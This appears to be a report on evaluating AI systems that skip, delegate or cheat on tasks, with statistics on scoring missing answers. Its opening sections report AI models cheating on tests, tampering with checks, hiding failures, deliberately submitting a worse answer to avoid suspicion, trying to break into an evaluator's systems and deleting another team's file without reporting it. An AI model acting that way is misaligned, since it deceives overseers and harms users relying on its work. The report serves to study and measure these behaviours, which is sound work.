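A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so what the model had learned about the grader had a much larger effect later in the run.

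A second set of tests suggests that the later version was not simply more responsive to any document it trained on. The researchers wrote documents about preferences in coding style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. When the documents set the grader's preferences against those of users or developers, the models sided with the grader more and more as training went on. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the effect changed comparatively little.

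The experiment also linked this tendency to cheating. Højmark and colleagues measured it in versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The o3 versions had received no safety training, so these figures do not describe the model OpenAI released. The tasks measured broken promises and coding style rather than hidden failures. But a model that follows its grader this closely will tend to produce whatever the grader accepts, which, if the grader is careless, includes work that only looks finished.

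Such a model may even avoid a perfect score. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An evaluator who looked only for implausibly high scores would have missed the cheating.

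### Cheating, and whether models report it

Evaluators have measured cheating more often than concealment, and the two only partly overlap. A model that finds a puzzle's answer online when the rules forbid searching is compensating, because it still gets the right answer. A model that fails to write a working program and tampers with the check so that the program passes is concealing its failure. Both would add a false success to the model's capability profile, but only concealment leaves the user with something that does not work.

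The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests where models search for a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counted as cheating any attempt to reach the goal by a shortcut outside the task or against its rules. All five models made such attempts. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs per model: 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

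These rates cover attempted cheating and are probably too low, because AISI's automatic monitor may have missed some cases. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published capability results. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and it attributes the differences between models largely to how developers trained them.

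When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they mentioned the action but said it was allowed. AISI thinks some of these cases may have been real misunderstandings of the rules. The models' written reasoning was also an unreliable guide because it often omitted the cheating. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

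AISI set up one test incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model should have reported that the task seemed impossible. Instead, it looked for another way to pass by trying to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. It tried so persistently that it set off a security alert, but it did no damage.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of worrying behaviour from the previous six months. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Model Claims It Doesn't Answer to Humans and Must Be 'Freed'* (2026), some involved models hiding errors and fabricating information. All six occurred while OpenAI was training or evaluating models internally. One involved GPT-5.6 Sol during its training, and the others involved unreleased systems. The cases show that concealment occurs outside experiments designed to provoke it, although OpenAI warned that they do not show how often such behaviour happens.

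### How common avoidance and concealment are

The most recent comparison of cheating rates comes from Gray Swan, an AI safety company. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's test puts agents through 25 scenarios, running each variant five times. The test counts as cheating tampering with the scoring, crossing forbidden boundaries, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, assigned to free up shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

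The table shows eight of the 20 models tested. Five of the figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal's article. Those for the two Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
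| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. The "far less" in the headlines is a comparison with rival companies' models, not with OpenAI's and Anthropic's own earlier ones. OpenAI's newest models cheated at much lower rates in this test than its older models did in AISI's, but the two tests used different tasks and definitions, so the difference does not measure progress. Google's two Gemini 4 models cheated less than Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same test, though age may not be the only difference between them.

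Rates vary widely on other tests too. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts and found that the rate of taking them ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

A low rate of cheating on one test may not hold under other conditions. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When the instructions said that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. If the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and even if an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% did. An evaluator who tests agents one at a time could badly underestimate how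 often a team of them will cheat.

All these rates are shares of total runs, so they can understate how much cheating matters to a capability profile. Suppose a model does 90% of its tasks properly and cheats in 4% of all runs, but only on tasks it would otherwise fail. It then cheats on 40% of the tasks it cannot do. As models improve, cheating at the same overall rate could cover a growing share of their remaining weaknesses.

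There is less evidence on avoidance, and most of it comes from older or smaller models. Those models usually attempted too much unless someone had trained or instructed them to hold back. An evaluator should therefore expect a similar model without such training to leave few blanks, and should look for its weaknesses among its wrong answers and doubtful successes. An agent is more likely to leave blanks or hand tasks over if its developer has rewarded delegation, especially if it can call on a stronger model. The leading models of late 2026 hide failures rarely or routinely, depending heavily on the developer and on how the agent's instructions define success.

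## How to score a system that skips some tasks

A system that has learned to skip or delegate tasks leaves gaps in its record, and the evaluator has to decide how to score each gap. Suppose she gives a system 200 verbal tasks and 200 spatial tasks, all four-option questions. It attempts 190 of the verbal tasks and gets 171 right, but attempts only 80 of the spatial tasks and gets 72 right.

Coverage, the share of offered tasks that the system attempts, is 95% for the verbal tasks and 40% for the spatial ones. Selective accuracy, the share of attempted tasks that it gets right, is 90% for both. An evaluator who looked only at selective accuracy would think the system was equally good at both.

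What the evaluator wants to know is how accurate the system would have been if it had attempted everything:

overall accuracy = coverage × selective accuracy + (1 − coverage) × accuracy on skipped tasks

The record includes everything except the accuracy on skipped tasks, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. Overall verbal accuracy is therefore between 85.5% and 90.5%, and overall spatial accuracy is between 36% and 96%. The width of each range equals the share of tasks the system skipped. Offering 2,000 spatial tasks instead of 200 would not narrow the range if the system still skipped 60% of them.

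Assumptions can narrow the range of possible scores. If the system would do no better on the tasks it skipped than on those it attempted, its spatial accuracy is at most 90%. If it would do at least as well as blind guessing, which gets a quarter of four-option questions right, its spatial accuracy is at least about 51%. Both assumptions are plausible, though a system that picks tempting wrong options can do worse than guessing. Together they still leave a range of 39 percentage points.

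### Why an answer is missing

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data by what the gaps depend on. *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (Guo and Xu, 2019) gives the standard definitions. Data are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to any of the answers. A faulty connection that lost 60% of the spatial questions at random would produce such gaps. The 80 remaining answers would be a fair sample, so 90% would be a fair estimate.

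Data are confusingly called "missing at random" if the gaps depend only on things the evaluator has recorded. Suppose she has rated 100 spatial tasks as easy and 100 as hard. The system attempts 70 of the easy ones and gets 66 right, and attempts 10 of the hard ones and gets 6 right. It scores 90% on the tasks it attempts, but it mostly skips hard ones. She can correct for that by giving the easy and hard tasks equal weight. The average of 94% and 60% is 77%.

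This correction works only if the ten hard tasks that the system attempted are typical of all the hard ones. If it picked the ten it could do, 77% is still too high. Whether an answer is missing then depends on what it would have been, even after the evaluator accounts for everything she recorded. A system that can predict which tasks it will fail is likely to produce this pattern, called non-ignorable missingness. Better difficulty ratings reduce the problem because they capture some of what the system responds to. They remove it only if the system has no information about its chances beyond what the ratings contain.

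More complex forms of reweighting have the same limit. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) studies a method for conversations that some users rate and others don't. The method predicts a rating for every conversation, then corrects the predictions using the ratings users gave, with extra weight on the kinds of conversation they seldom rate. In the standard setting, the result is reliable in large samples if either the predictions or the weights are right. But the method assumes that ratings are missing at random and that every kind of conversation has some chance of being rated. If the invented system had attempted no hard spatial tasks, there would have been no results on those tasks to give extra weight to.

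### What the simple rules assume

Most scoring rules fill the gaps with a fixed assumption. The table shows three of them applied to the invented system.

| Treatment of a skip | Verbal score | Spatial score | Assumption about skipped tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 90% | 90% | The system would do as well on them as on the tasks it attempted |
| Count it as wrong | 85.5% | 36% | The system would get them all wrong |
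| Give a quarter of a point | 87% | 51% | The system would guess blindly |

The choice of rule barely affects the verbal score but moves the spatial score by 54 points.

*On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data* (Robitzsch, 2021) compares several ways to score skipped questions, using simulated 20-question exams with 1,500 students whose true abilities are known. In some exams, students skipped only questions they would have got wrong. With 10% of answers missing, dropping the skipped questions overestimated average ability by 0.16 standard deviations, while counting them as wrong gave the correct average. In others, skipping depended only on each student's general tendency to leave blanks. Counting skips as wrong then underestimated average ability by 0.14 standard deviations, and dropping them overestimated it by 0.04. The best rule therefore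 depends on the reason for skipping, which an evaluator of a real AI system usually doesn't know.

Fitting a curve of success against demand level can still overestimate a system's ability if the fit uses only attempted tasks. Suppose that at every demand level a system attempts 80% of the tasks it would get right and 20% of those it would get wrong. Its odds of success (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) are then four times as high among attempted tasks as among all tasks. In the formula from the section on fitting profiles, the true odds are exp(a(θ − d)), so multiplying them by four has the same effect as raising the ability θ by ln(4)/a. With a slope of 1, a system with a true ability of 4 will appear to have an ability of about 5.4. The attempted tasks also follow the shifted curve exactly, so the evaluator can't detect the error by checking how well the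 curve fits.

An evaluator may need different rules for different kinds of missing answers. Test designers distinguish questions that a student omitted from questions at the end of the test that the student never reached. PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, stopped counting unreached questions as wrong in 2015. The decision matters most for Sweden, where almost half of the missing answers in the 2018 mathematics test were unreached questions. Robitzsch found that Sweden's average was 492 if every missing answer counted as wrong and 499 if only omitted questions did. An AI agent that runs out of tokens partway through a test also leaves questions unreached, and those missing answers may reflect its token limit or speed more than the abilities that the questions test.

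### Exams that let students choose

Exams that let students choose which questions to answer raise the same problem. *How Well Can We Equate Test Forms That Are Constructed by Examinees?* (Wainer, Wang and Thissen, 1991) points out that such an exam is in effect several different exams, each put together by the students who take it. Examiners normally adjust scores when one version of a test is harder than another, which is called equating, but the usual methods do not strictly apply when students choose their own versions. *Problem choice by test takers* (Linn, Betebenner and Wheeler, 1998) reports that scores on an Oregon state test varied according to which of two problems students had picked.

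To equate these versions, an examiner needs to know how students would have done on the questions they skipped. She can assume that they would have done as well as equally able students who chose those questions, but she cannot test this from the exam results, because the answers she would need are missing. Allen, Holland and Thayer (1993) argued in *The Optional Essay Problem and the Hypothesis of Equal Difficulty AP* that every method of adjusting scores on optional essays must assume something about unobserved data.

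To check the assumption, Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, asked more than 200 high school students which questions they would rather answer, then had them answer every question. *A new item response theory model to adjust data allowing examinee choice* (Pena, Costa and Oliveira, 2018) describes the results for one pair in which the second question was much harder. Only 20% of students preferred the harder question, and they chose badly, since they did far better on the easier one. The students who preferred the easier question did better on both questions than those who preferred the harder one.

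The students who chose a question and those who skipped it therefore differed in ability, and the weaker students were also worse at choosing. Thissen and colleagues concluded that an exam that offers choice can be fair only when the choice is unnecessary. Wainer and Thissen (1994), in *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, added that choice does not reliably bring out students' best performance. They accepted it in standardized tests only where the reasons for choosing are unrelated to what the test measures. A system that skips spatial tasks because it is bad at them does not meet that condition.

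Bradlow and Thomas (1998), in *Item Response Theory Models Applied to Data Allowing Examinee Choice*, worked out when the standard statistical models remain valid for tests that let students choose which questions to answer. Except in extraordinary circumstances, the models require two conditions. After accounting for the observed answers, students' choices must not depend on how they would have answered the omitted questions, or on their underlying ability. A system that skips tasks it senses are difficult violates the first condition.

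Bradlow and Thomas also simulated 5,000 students taking a test with 50 compulsory questions and 75 pairs of questions to choose from. When students' choices depended on how they would have answered the questions they skipped, the standard model underestimated the difficulty of the optional questions. Pena and colleagues report that it also underestimated the difficulty of the compulsory questions, though less severely. Letting students choose questions in one part of a test can therefore distort the results on another part. Rating each task's demands from its content, as ADeLe does, protects the difficulty estimates from this distortion, but not the ability estimates.

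### Modelling the tendency to answer

Another approach treats the tendency to answer as a second trait and estimates it alongside ability. Bacci and Bartolucci (2018), in *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses*, trace the idea to Frederic Lord, who in 1983 proposed a trait for the "temperament" of test-takers. In a common version, the usual curve gives the probability of a right answer, and a second curve gives the probability of any answer:

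P(attempt) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ξ − β)))

Here ξ (xi) is the test-taker's tendency to answer, and β is higher for questions that people often skip. The statistical model also estimates the correlation between ξ and ability across test-takers. If people who skip a lot also tend to do badly on the questions they answer, the correlation is positive, and the model lowers the estimated ability of anyone who skips a lot.

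In *An empirical analysis of choice effects in examinee-selected items*, Liu and Wang checked related models against complete data. They had 513 students, aged about 14, choose one question from each of seven pairs and then answer both. When the researchers hid the answers to the unchosen questions, models with a trait for choice came closer to the complete-data results than standard models did. The trait was also positively correlated with mathematical ability.

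The approach is harder to apply to one AI system, because a single ability and a single tendency to answer provide no correlation to estimate. The evaluator would have to estimate the correlation from many other systems and assume that hers resembles them. One general tendency also fits the invented system badly, which attempts 95% of verbal tasks and 40% of spatial ones. Bacci and Bartolucci mention using a separate tendency for each ability, but this makes the model more complex.

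There is a more basic limitation. The model assumes that, for a given ability and tendency to answer, whether someone attempts a question is unrelated to whether they would get that particular question right. This allows for a test-taker who is cautious in general, but not for one who recognises individual questions that it will fail. The Mislevy-Wu model, which Robitzsch favours, adds a term for this:

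P(attempt) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ξ − β + kx)))

Here x is 1 if the test-taker would get the question right and 0 if not, and k measures how much that affects the decision to answer. If k is zero, the model is the same as the earlier one. If k is very large, test-takers skip only questions they would get wrong, so it is correct to count skips as wrong.

Robitzsch fitted these models to the 2018 PISA mathematics results of 167,092 students in 45 countries. A version of the Mislevy-Wu model fitted best in 44 of the countries. For questions that required a written answer, the median estimate of k was 2.61, so the odds of answering were about 14 times as high for a student who would have been right as for one who would have been wrong. For multiple-choice questions, the median was 0.48, and the odds were only 1.6 times as high. An evaluator should not apply these numbers to AI systems, because they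 come from teenagers taking a test with little at stake for them. They do suggest that an evaluator should treat skips on open-ended and multiple-choice questions separately.

Nobody observes x for a skipped question, so the estimate of k depends on the curves having the shape the model assumes. The choice of model can matter a good deal. Ireland ranked anywhere from 15th to 23rd in mathematics, depending on how missing answers were treated. Robitzsch also thinks that fit should not determine the choice of model. If a scoring method treats skips leniently, a country can raise its score by telling students to omit questions they can't do. A developer could do the same by training an AI system to skip them.

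### Making the system answer

The most direct solution is to collect the missing answers. Culpepper and Balamuta (2015), in *A Hierarchical Model for Accuracy and Choice on Standardized Tests*, used a design in which people answer two questions and then choose one, so no answers are missing. An evaluator can get a similar result with an AI system by running each task twice in separate sessions, once with the option to skip and once without. Unlike a student, a system that keeps no memory between sessions will not remember the task the second time.

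If running everything twice costs too much, the evaluator can rerun a random sample of the skipped tasks. In the example, the evaluator draws 40 of the 120 skipped spatial tasks and runs them as forced attempts, in which the system is not allowed to skip. The system gets 10 right, or 25%. If the other 80 are similar, it would get about 30 of the 120 skipped tasks right. With the 72 it had already got right, its estimated score is 102 out of 200, or 51%.

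With only 40 forced attempts, the evaluator can estimate overall spatial accuracy at roughly 45% to 60%, allowing for a reasonable margin of error. That is much narrower than the original range of 36% to 96%, and it requires no assumptions about why the system skipped tasks. The sample has to be random, because if she forced only the tasks that looked most interesting or feasible, she would replace the system's selection with her own. The system skipped only ten verbal tasks, so she can force all of them.

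The 51% matches the score from giving a quarter of a point for each skip, because the system did no better than blind guessing on the tasks it was forced to answer. It includes about 30 lucky guesses on those tasks, so it overstates how many spatial tasks the system can actually solve. A standard correction subtracts one right answer for every three wrong ones, since someone guessing among four options gets, on average, one right for every three wrong. With 102 right and 98 wrong, this leaves about 69 tasks, or 35%, which is close to the 36% from counting skips as wrong. Here, counting skips as wrong can therefore be used to estimate what the system can solve, and giving chance credit can be used to estimate how it would score if it had to answer every task.

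### Whether a forced attempt is sincere

A forced answer measures ability only if the system tries to get it right. Wainer and Thissen wanted examiners who allow choice to collect answers from an unselected sample of "fully motivated" examinees, and Culpepper and Balamuta used payments to encourage sensible choices. An evaluator of an AI system has to rely on the system's instructions and training, and a system told that it must answer can comply by picking a letter at random. On 40 four-option questions, she would expect ten right answers both from a system that tried but knew none of the answers and from one that never tried.

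To check for this, she could apply the no-skipping instruction to a random sample of the 80 spatial tasks that the system attempted voluntarily. If its accuracy on them stays near 90%, the instruction does little harm. If it falls sharply, the 25% may partly reflect the way she forced the answers. This check will not catch a system that tries only on tasks it likes, so she should also look at the forced answers. If the system chooses the same letter every time, that suggests it is not attempting the tasks. She can also change a detail that should alter the right answer, such as a shape's direction of rotation, and see whether the system's answer changes, as with the train times in the first section.

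A score far below chance would need a different explanation, because blind guessing gets three or fewer right out of 40 only about once in 200 tries. The system might be recognising the right answers and avoiding them, which would be sandbagging, or it might have a consistent misconception that leads it to the wrong option.

Some gaps will remain however she words the instruction, because a model may keep refusing or a filter may block its answers. For those tasks she still has only the upper and lower bounds, now calculated over fewer gaps.

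### How language-model evaluations treat refusals

As the section on training described, most popular benchmarks give "I don't know" no credit, so a skip counts as wrong. Statistical studies of language models more often leave missing results out. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) fits ability and difficulty using only the system-question pairs that have a result. Unlike a plain average, this adjusts for some systems having faced harder questions than others. The paper requires at least two questions per system and three systems per question, and it warns that answers missing for non-ignorable reasons may still bias the estimates. An evaluator can check whether the gaps affect her conclusion by repeating the analysis twice, counting every missing result first as a failure and then as a success.

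Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) simulated all three kinds of missing data in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* to test a fast new method of fitting ability and difficulty. For data missing completely at random, they removed up to 80% of results, citing slow connections, usage limits and safety refusals as real causes. For data missing at random, they made gaps more likely for models and questions further down their lists. For non-ignorable gaps, they picked some questions at random and deleted every wrong answer to them, to imitate questions that trigger a model's safety training or fall outside what it has learned. They therefore treated refusals both as random gaps and as gaps that hide wrong answers, and the simulations cannot show which fits real refusals better.

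When the gaps were non-ignorable, the new method still ranked the simulated models accurately, while an established program failed to produce estimates. But the test was easier than the problem of evaluating a system that avoids its weaknesses. Qu and colleagues deleted every wrong answer to some questions, so the remaining answers to those questions were all right and could no longer separate strong models from weak ones. The method could still rank the models by their results on the questions with no deletions. If a system skips whatever it is bad at throughout a test, there is no such set of complete results.

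## What the choice of tasks reveals

An evaluator can correct a score for skipped tasks, but the skips can also be evidence of weakness, because a system that can sense its limits will tend to skip tasks it would fail. *Choosing* (Thissen and Wainer, 1992) proposes measuring students' proficiency from which questions they choose to answer, without marking any of the answers, and argues that the result may be as reliable as a traditional mark.

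The method works only if strong and weak students choose differently. They did in the experiment by Thissen, Wainer and Wang described in the last section, where students who preferred the easier question did better on both. In an invented example, an exam has ten pairs of questions, and strong students pick the easier question in a pair 80% of the time, while weak students do so 60% of the time. Each easier pick favours "strong" by 80 to 60, and each harder pick favours "weak" by 40 to 20. If a student picks the easier question in nine of the ten pairs, her choices favour "strong" by about 6.7 to 1, before anyone reads her answers.

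To use those odds, an examiner would first have to learn the 80% and 60% figures by marking an earlier group's answers. The odds would also stop holding once students knew that their choices counted, because a teacher could coach them to spot the easier question.

Thissen and Wainer also recommended that students record their choice before they start to answer, so that the examiner still learns something if they leave the question blank. An evaluator can likewise have an agent name the task it will take before it begins.

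### Animals that may decline a trial

Psychologists have studied a similar choice in animals, which cannot report how sure they are. In an opt-out experiment, the animal faces trials of varying difficulty and may decline some. In 1995, J. David Smith and colleagues described a dolphin that had learned to tell a 2,100-hertz tone from lower ones. It mostly used a third "decline" paddle for tones close to 2,100 hertz, which were the hardest to tell apart. In 2007, Foote and Crystal found a similar pattern in rats that judged whether a burst of noise was short or long. A right answer earned six food pellets, a wrong one earned none, and declining earned three. The rats declined most often when the noise was of medium length, and they did worse on difficult noises when they had to answer than when they chose to.

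Critics objected that the animals may have learned which stimuli to avoid without sensing their own uncertainty. Noises of medium length often led to no food. A rat could learn that declining the test after these noises brings food, just as it learned that pressing one lever after short noises does.

Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment on rhesus monkeys is harder to explain this way. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a memory test. It had to choose before the test pictures appeared, so nothing on the screen showed how hard the test would be. The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. They also declined the test more often when Hampton had shown them no picture to remember.

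The dispute matters less to an evaluator than to a psychologist, because a rat that has merely learned to avoid middling noises still declines the ones it is likely to get wrong. But a system that judges tasks by their appearance can fail to skip hard ones when the material is new and they look easy. And if it skips only tasks that look hard, the evaluator could learn as much from reading the tasks as from seeing which ones it skips.

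### Separating sensitivity from caution

How often a system skips tasks depends partly on how well it can tell the tasks it would fail from those it would solve (its sensitivity) and partly on how sure it has to be before it attempts one (its caution). An evaluator can separate the two using signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, but she needs to know how the system would do on the tasks it skips. She can estimate this by forcing the system to attempt them.

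Suppose a system attempts 90% of the tasks it would solve and 40% of those it would fail. The theory assumes that each task produces some level of confidence, and that the system attempts a task when this level is above a cut-off. The levels for tasks it would solve form a bell curve, and the levels for tasks it would fail form a lower curve of the same width. Since 90% of the higher curve is above the cut-off, the cut-off must be 1.28 standard deviations below that curve's centre. Since 40% of the lower curve is above it, the cut-off must be 0.25 standard deviations above that curve's centre. The distance between the centres is the sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

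d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.40) = 1.28 − (−0.25) ≈ 1.53

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A system that cannot tell the tasks it would solve from the tasks it would fail attempts both kinds at the same rate and has a d′ of zero. With a d′ of 1.53, there is an 86% chance that the system would be more confident about a random task it would solve than about a random task it would fail.

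A change in caution moves the cut-off but not the curves. The table shows this for a system that would solve half of all the tasks and whose d′ is 1.53 in every row.

| Caution | Attempts, of tasks it would solve | Attempts, of tasks it would fail | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 98% | 70% | 84% | 58% |
| Low | 90% | 40% | 65% | 69% |
| High | 70% | 16% | 43% | 82% |
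| Very high | 50% | 6% | 28% | 89% |

Selective accuracy rises from 58% to 89% although the system has become neither more able nor better at recognising its weaknesses.

### Predicting success in advance

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured both qualities by asking models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks, then having them attempt the tasks separately. They switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although Anthropic's Claude models showed an improving trend.

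In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model a series of nine work contracts. A success earned $1, a failure cost $1, and declining cost nothing. They chose tasks that each model had a 50% chance of completing, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, but it became no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed close to zero. The system in the table would also earn more by becoming more cautious, going from about 14 cents per contract offered in the first row to 25 cents in the second, with the same d′.

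The models' decisions roughly matched their own estimates of success, but the models accepted too many contracts because those estimates were too high. An evaluator should therefore not assume that a model can do a task just because it didn't skip it.

Models did not reliably get better at judging their chances of success as they worked. In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models multi-step software problems and asked for a new estimate after each step. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The models with extended reasoning did no better than the others.

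Asking models about things other than their confidence may produce more useful self-assessments. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models answer questions from 38 kinds of task and then rate their answers in several ways, including how much effort the task took and how able they were to do it. When the researchers used each model's most informative rating instead of its stated confidence, the chance that a right answer would get a better rating than a wrong one was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average. This somewhat overstates the advantage, because they picked the best of several ratings after seeing the results, but effort and ability consistently outperformed confidence. Effort was most informative on tasks that required reasoning, while ability and confidence were most informative on tasks that required recall.

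Asking a model about a whole category of tasks works less well than asking about individual ones. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, a 2025 paper, found that models' ratings of their own skill from a task description were comparatively unreliable predictors of success. So an agent that declines all tax questions because it "is not good at tax" gives weaker evidence of its abilities than one that declines some tax questions and answers others.

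Training can improve these predictions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents to estimate at each step whether they would finish the task, using the successes and failures that reinforcement learning already records. Even a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal of the outcome. Yang and colleagues found that after training, each model's decisions to delegate tracked its own ability and not just how hard the problems were for another model.

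### The Delegate Game

A stated probability is still a self-report, and a model may have learned from its training text what a plausible estimate sounds like. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts the opt-out experiments to avoid this problem. In its Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, aiming to get the team as many right answers as possible. The prompt includes a constructed record of an earlier round, which shows how often the teammate was right.

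Ackerman tested 17 models on four sets of questions. One set had difficult multiple-choice science questions, and another had short-answer questions about obscure facts. The other two used the same material with the formats swapped. Before the game, each model took all the questions as an ordinary test, so Ackerman knew which ones it tended to get right.

A model might have delegated questions merely because they looked hard, so Ackerman measured each question's topic, length and share of non-alphabetic characters and, where available, its answer type or human ratings of its difficulty. Some models also estimated what percentage of college-educated people would know the answer. Ackerman then calculated a partial correlation, which shows how closely the decision to answer tracked earlier success after accounting for these surface cues. A value of 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 would mean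 no relationship.

The highest value for any model on any set was 0.3. Many models scored significantly above zero on at least one set, but few did so on all four. Newer models generally did better.

These results may understate how well models can detect their own uncertainty. Correctness is only a rough guide to a model's confidence, because a model may guess correctly or be confidently wrong. For models that report the probability of each possible answer, Ackerman also measured how evenly the probability was spread over the options in the earlier test, since a more even spread suggests more uncertainty. The correlation between this measure and the decision to answer reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. This measure is a better test of whether models use a signal of uncertainty, but an evaluator looking for weaknesses needs skips that predict failure, so the lower figure for correctness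 is more relevant.

Surface cues often influenced a model's decisions at least as much as its own record did, and sometimes misled it. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy rather than lower. For example, several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, even though they did better than average on them.

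Some models also hardly delegated at all. Almost all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some remained very hesitant even when the teammate's record was perfect. OpenAI's models were especially inclined to answer the questions themselves, which Ackerman suggests may come from the training that shapes a model's personality. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose well enough for the team to beat both the model alone and the teammate alone. The team did so on two sets of questions, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

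A later study, Ackerman's *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), tested 28 models on whether they recognised that they lacked information. In one version, the model's character has left a room, other people may have moved an object there since, and the model can give up half a point to ask a teammate where the object is. Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at asking only when it needed to, but with it, several recent models matched the human participants. An evaluator who compares skips should therefore keep the reasoning setting fixed, because changing it may alter a system's sensitivity without altering its ability at the task.

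### How one sentence changes what a model delegates

A reasoning model often writes that it is confident or doubtful before it decides whether to get help. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested how much such a remark affects the decision. They stopped a model just before it finished reasoning about a question and inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer." The model then continued and either answered or called a tool for help. Everything before the inserted sentence was identical, so any systematic difference in the model's decisions came from that sentence.

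The researchers tested nine open-weight models on two sets of questions that required combining several facts. Expressing doubt led to more delegation than expressing confidence in all 18 combinations of model and question set, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points.

To see whether the inserted sentence of doubt changed the right decisions, the researchers also ran each model without the tool. A change counted as appropriate if the model switched to the tool on a question it had got wrong alone, or switched to answering on one it had got right. A median of 42% of the changes were appropriate, only 2 percentage points more than if the same number of changes had been made at random, so the changes depended little on whether the models needed help.

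Results varied between models. On one set of questions, Qwen3-4B's changes were 18.8 points better than random selection, and Gemma4-E2B's were 7.9 points worse.

An evaluator can learn more about ordinary skips from the decisions models made without an inserted sentence. In 17 of the 18 combinations, the model delegated more often on questions it would fail than on those it would solve, but the median gap was just 5.6 percentage points. Here too, models were reluctant to delegate, answering between 19% and 96% of the questions themselves even when the prompt described a free expert who always gave the correct answer.

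### Tedium and other preferences

AI systems skip some tasks for reasons that have little to do with the chance of success. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models pairs of tasks and required them to start work on the one they chose. The paper uses "preference" to mean a stable tendency to choose some tasks over others, and takes no position on whether models have feelings about the tasks.

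In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 temperatures or 40. Half the task types were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and half were creative, such as writing crossword clues. At the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious. A general preference for short answers would not explain this difference, because it would affect both kinds of task equally.

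Tedium had a larger effect on more capable models. The trend was strong among models that always reason before answering (a correlation of 0.83) but uncertain among those that do not. A strong model may therefore avoid a long list of conversions that it could do correctly, while a weaker model chooses it. *Social Priors* (2026), which used a similar design, calls tedium the largest known preference in this area of research.

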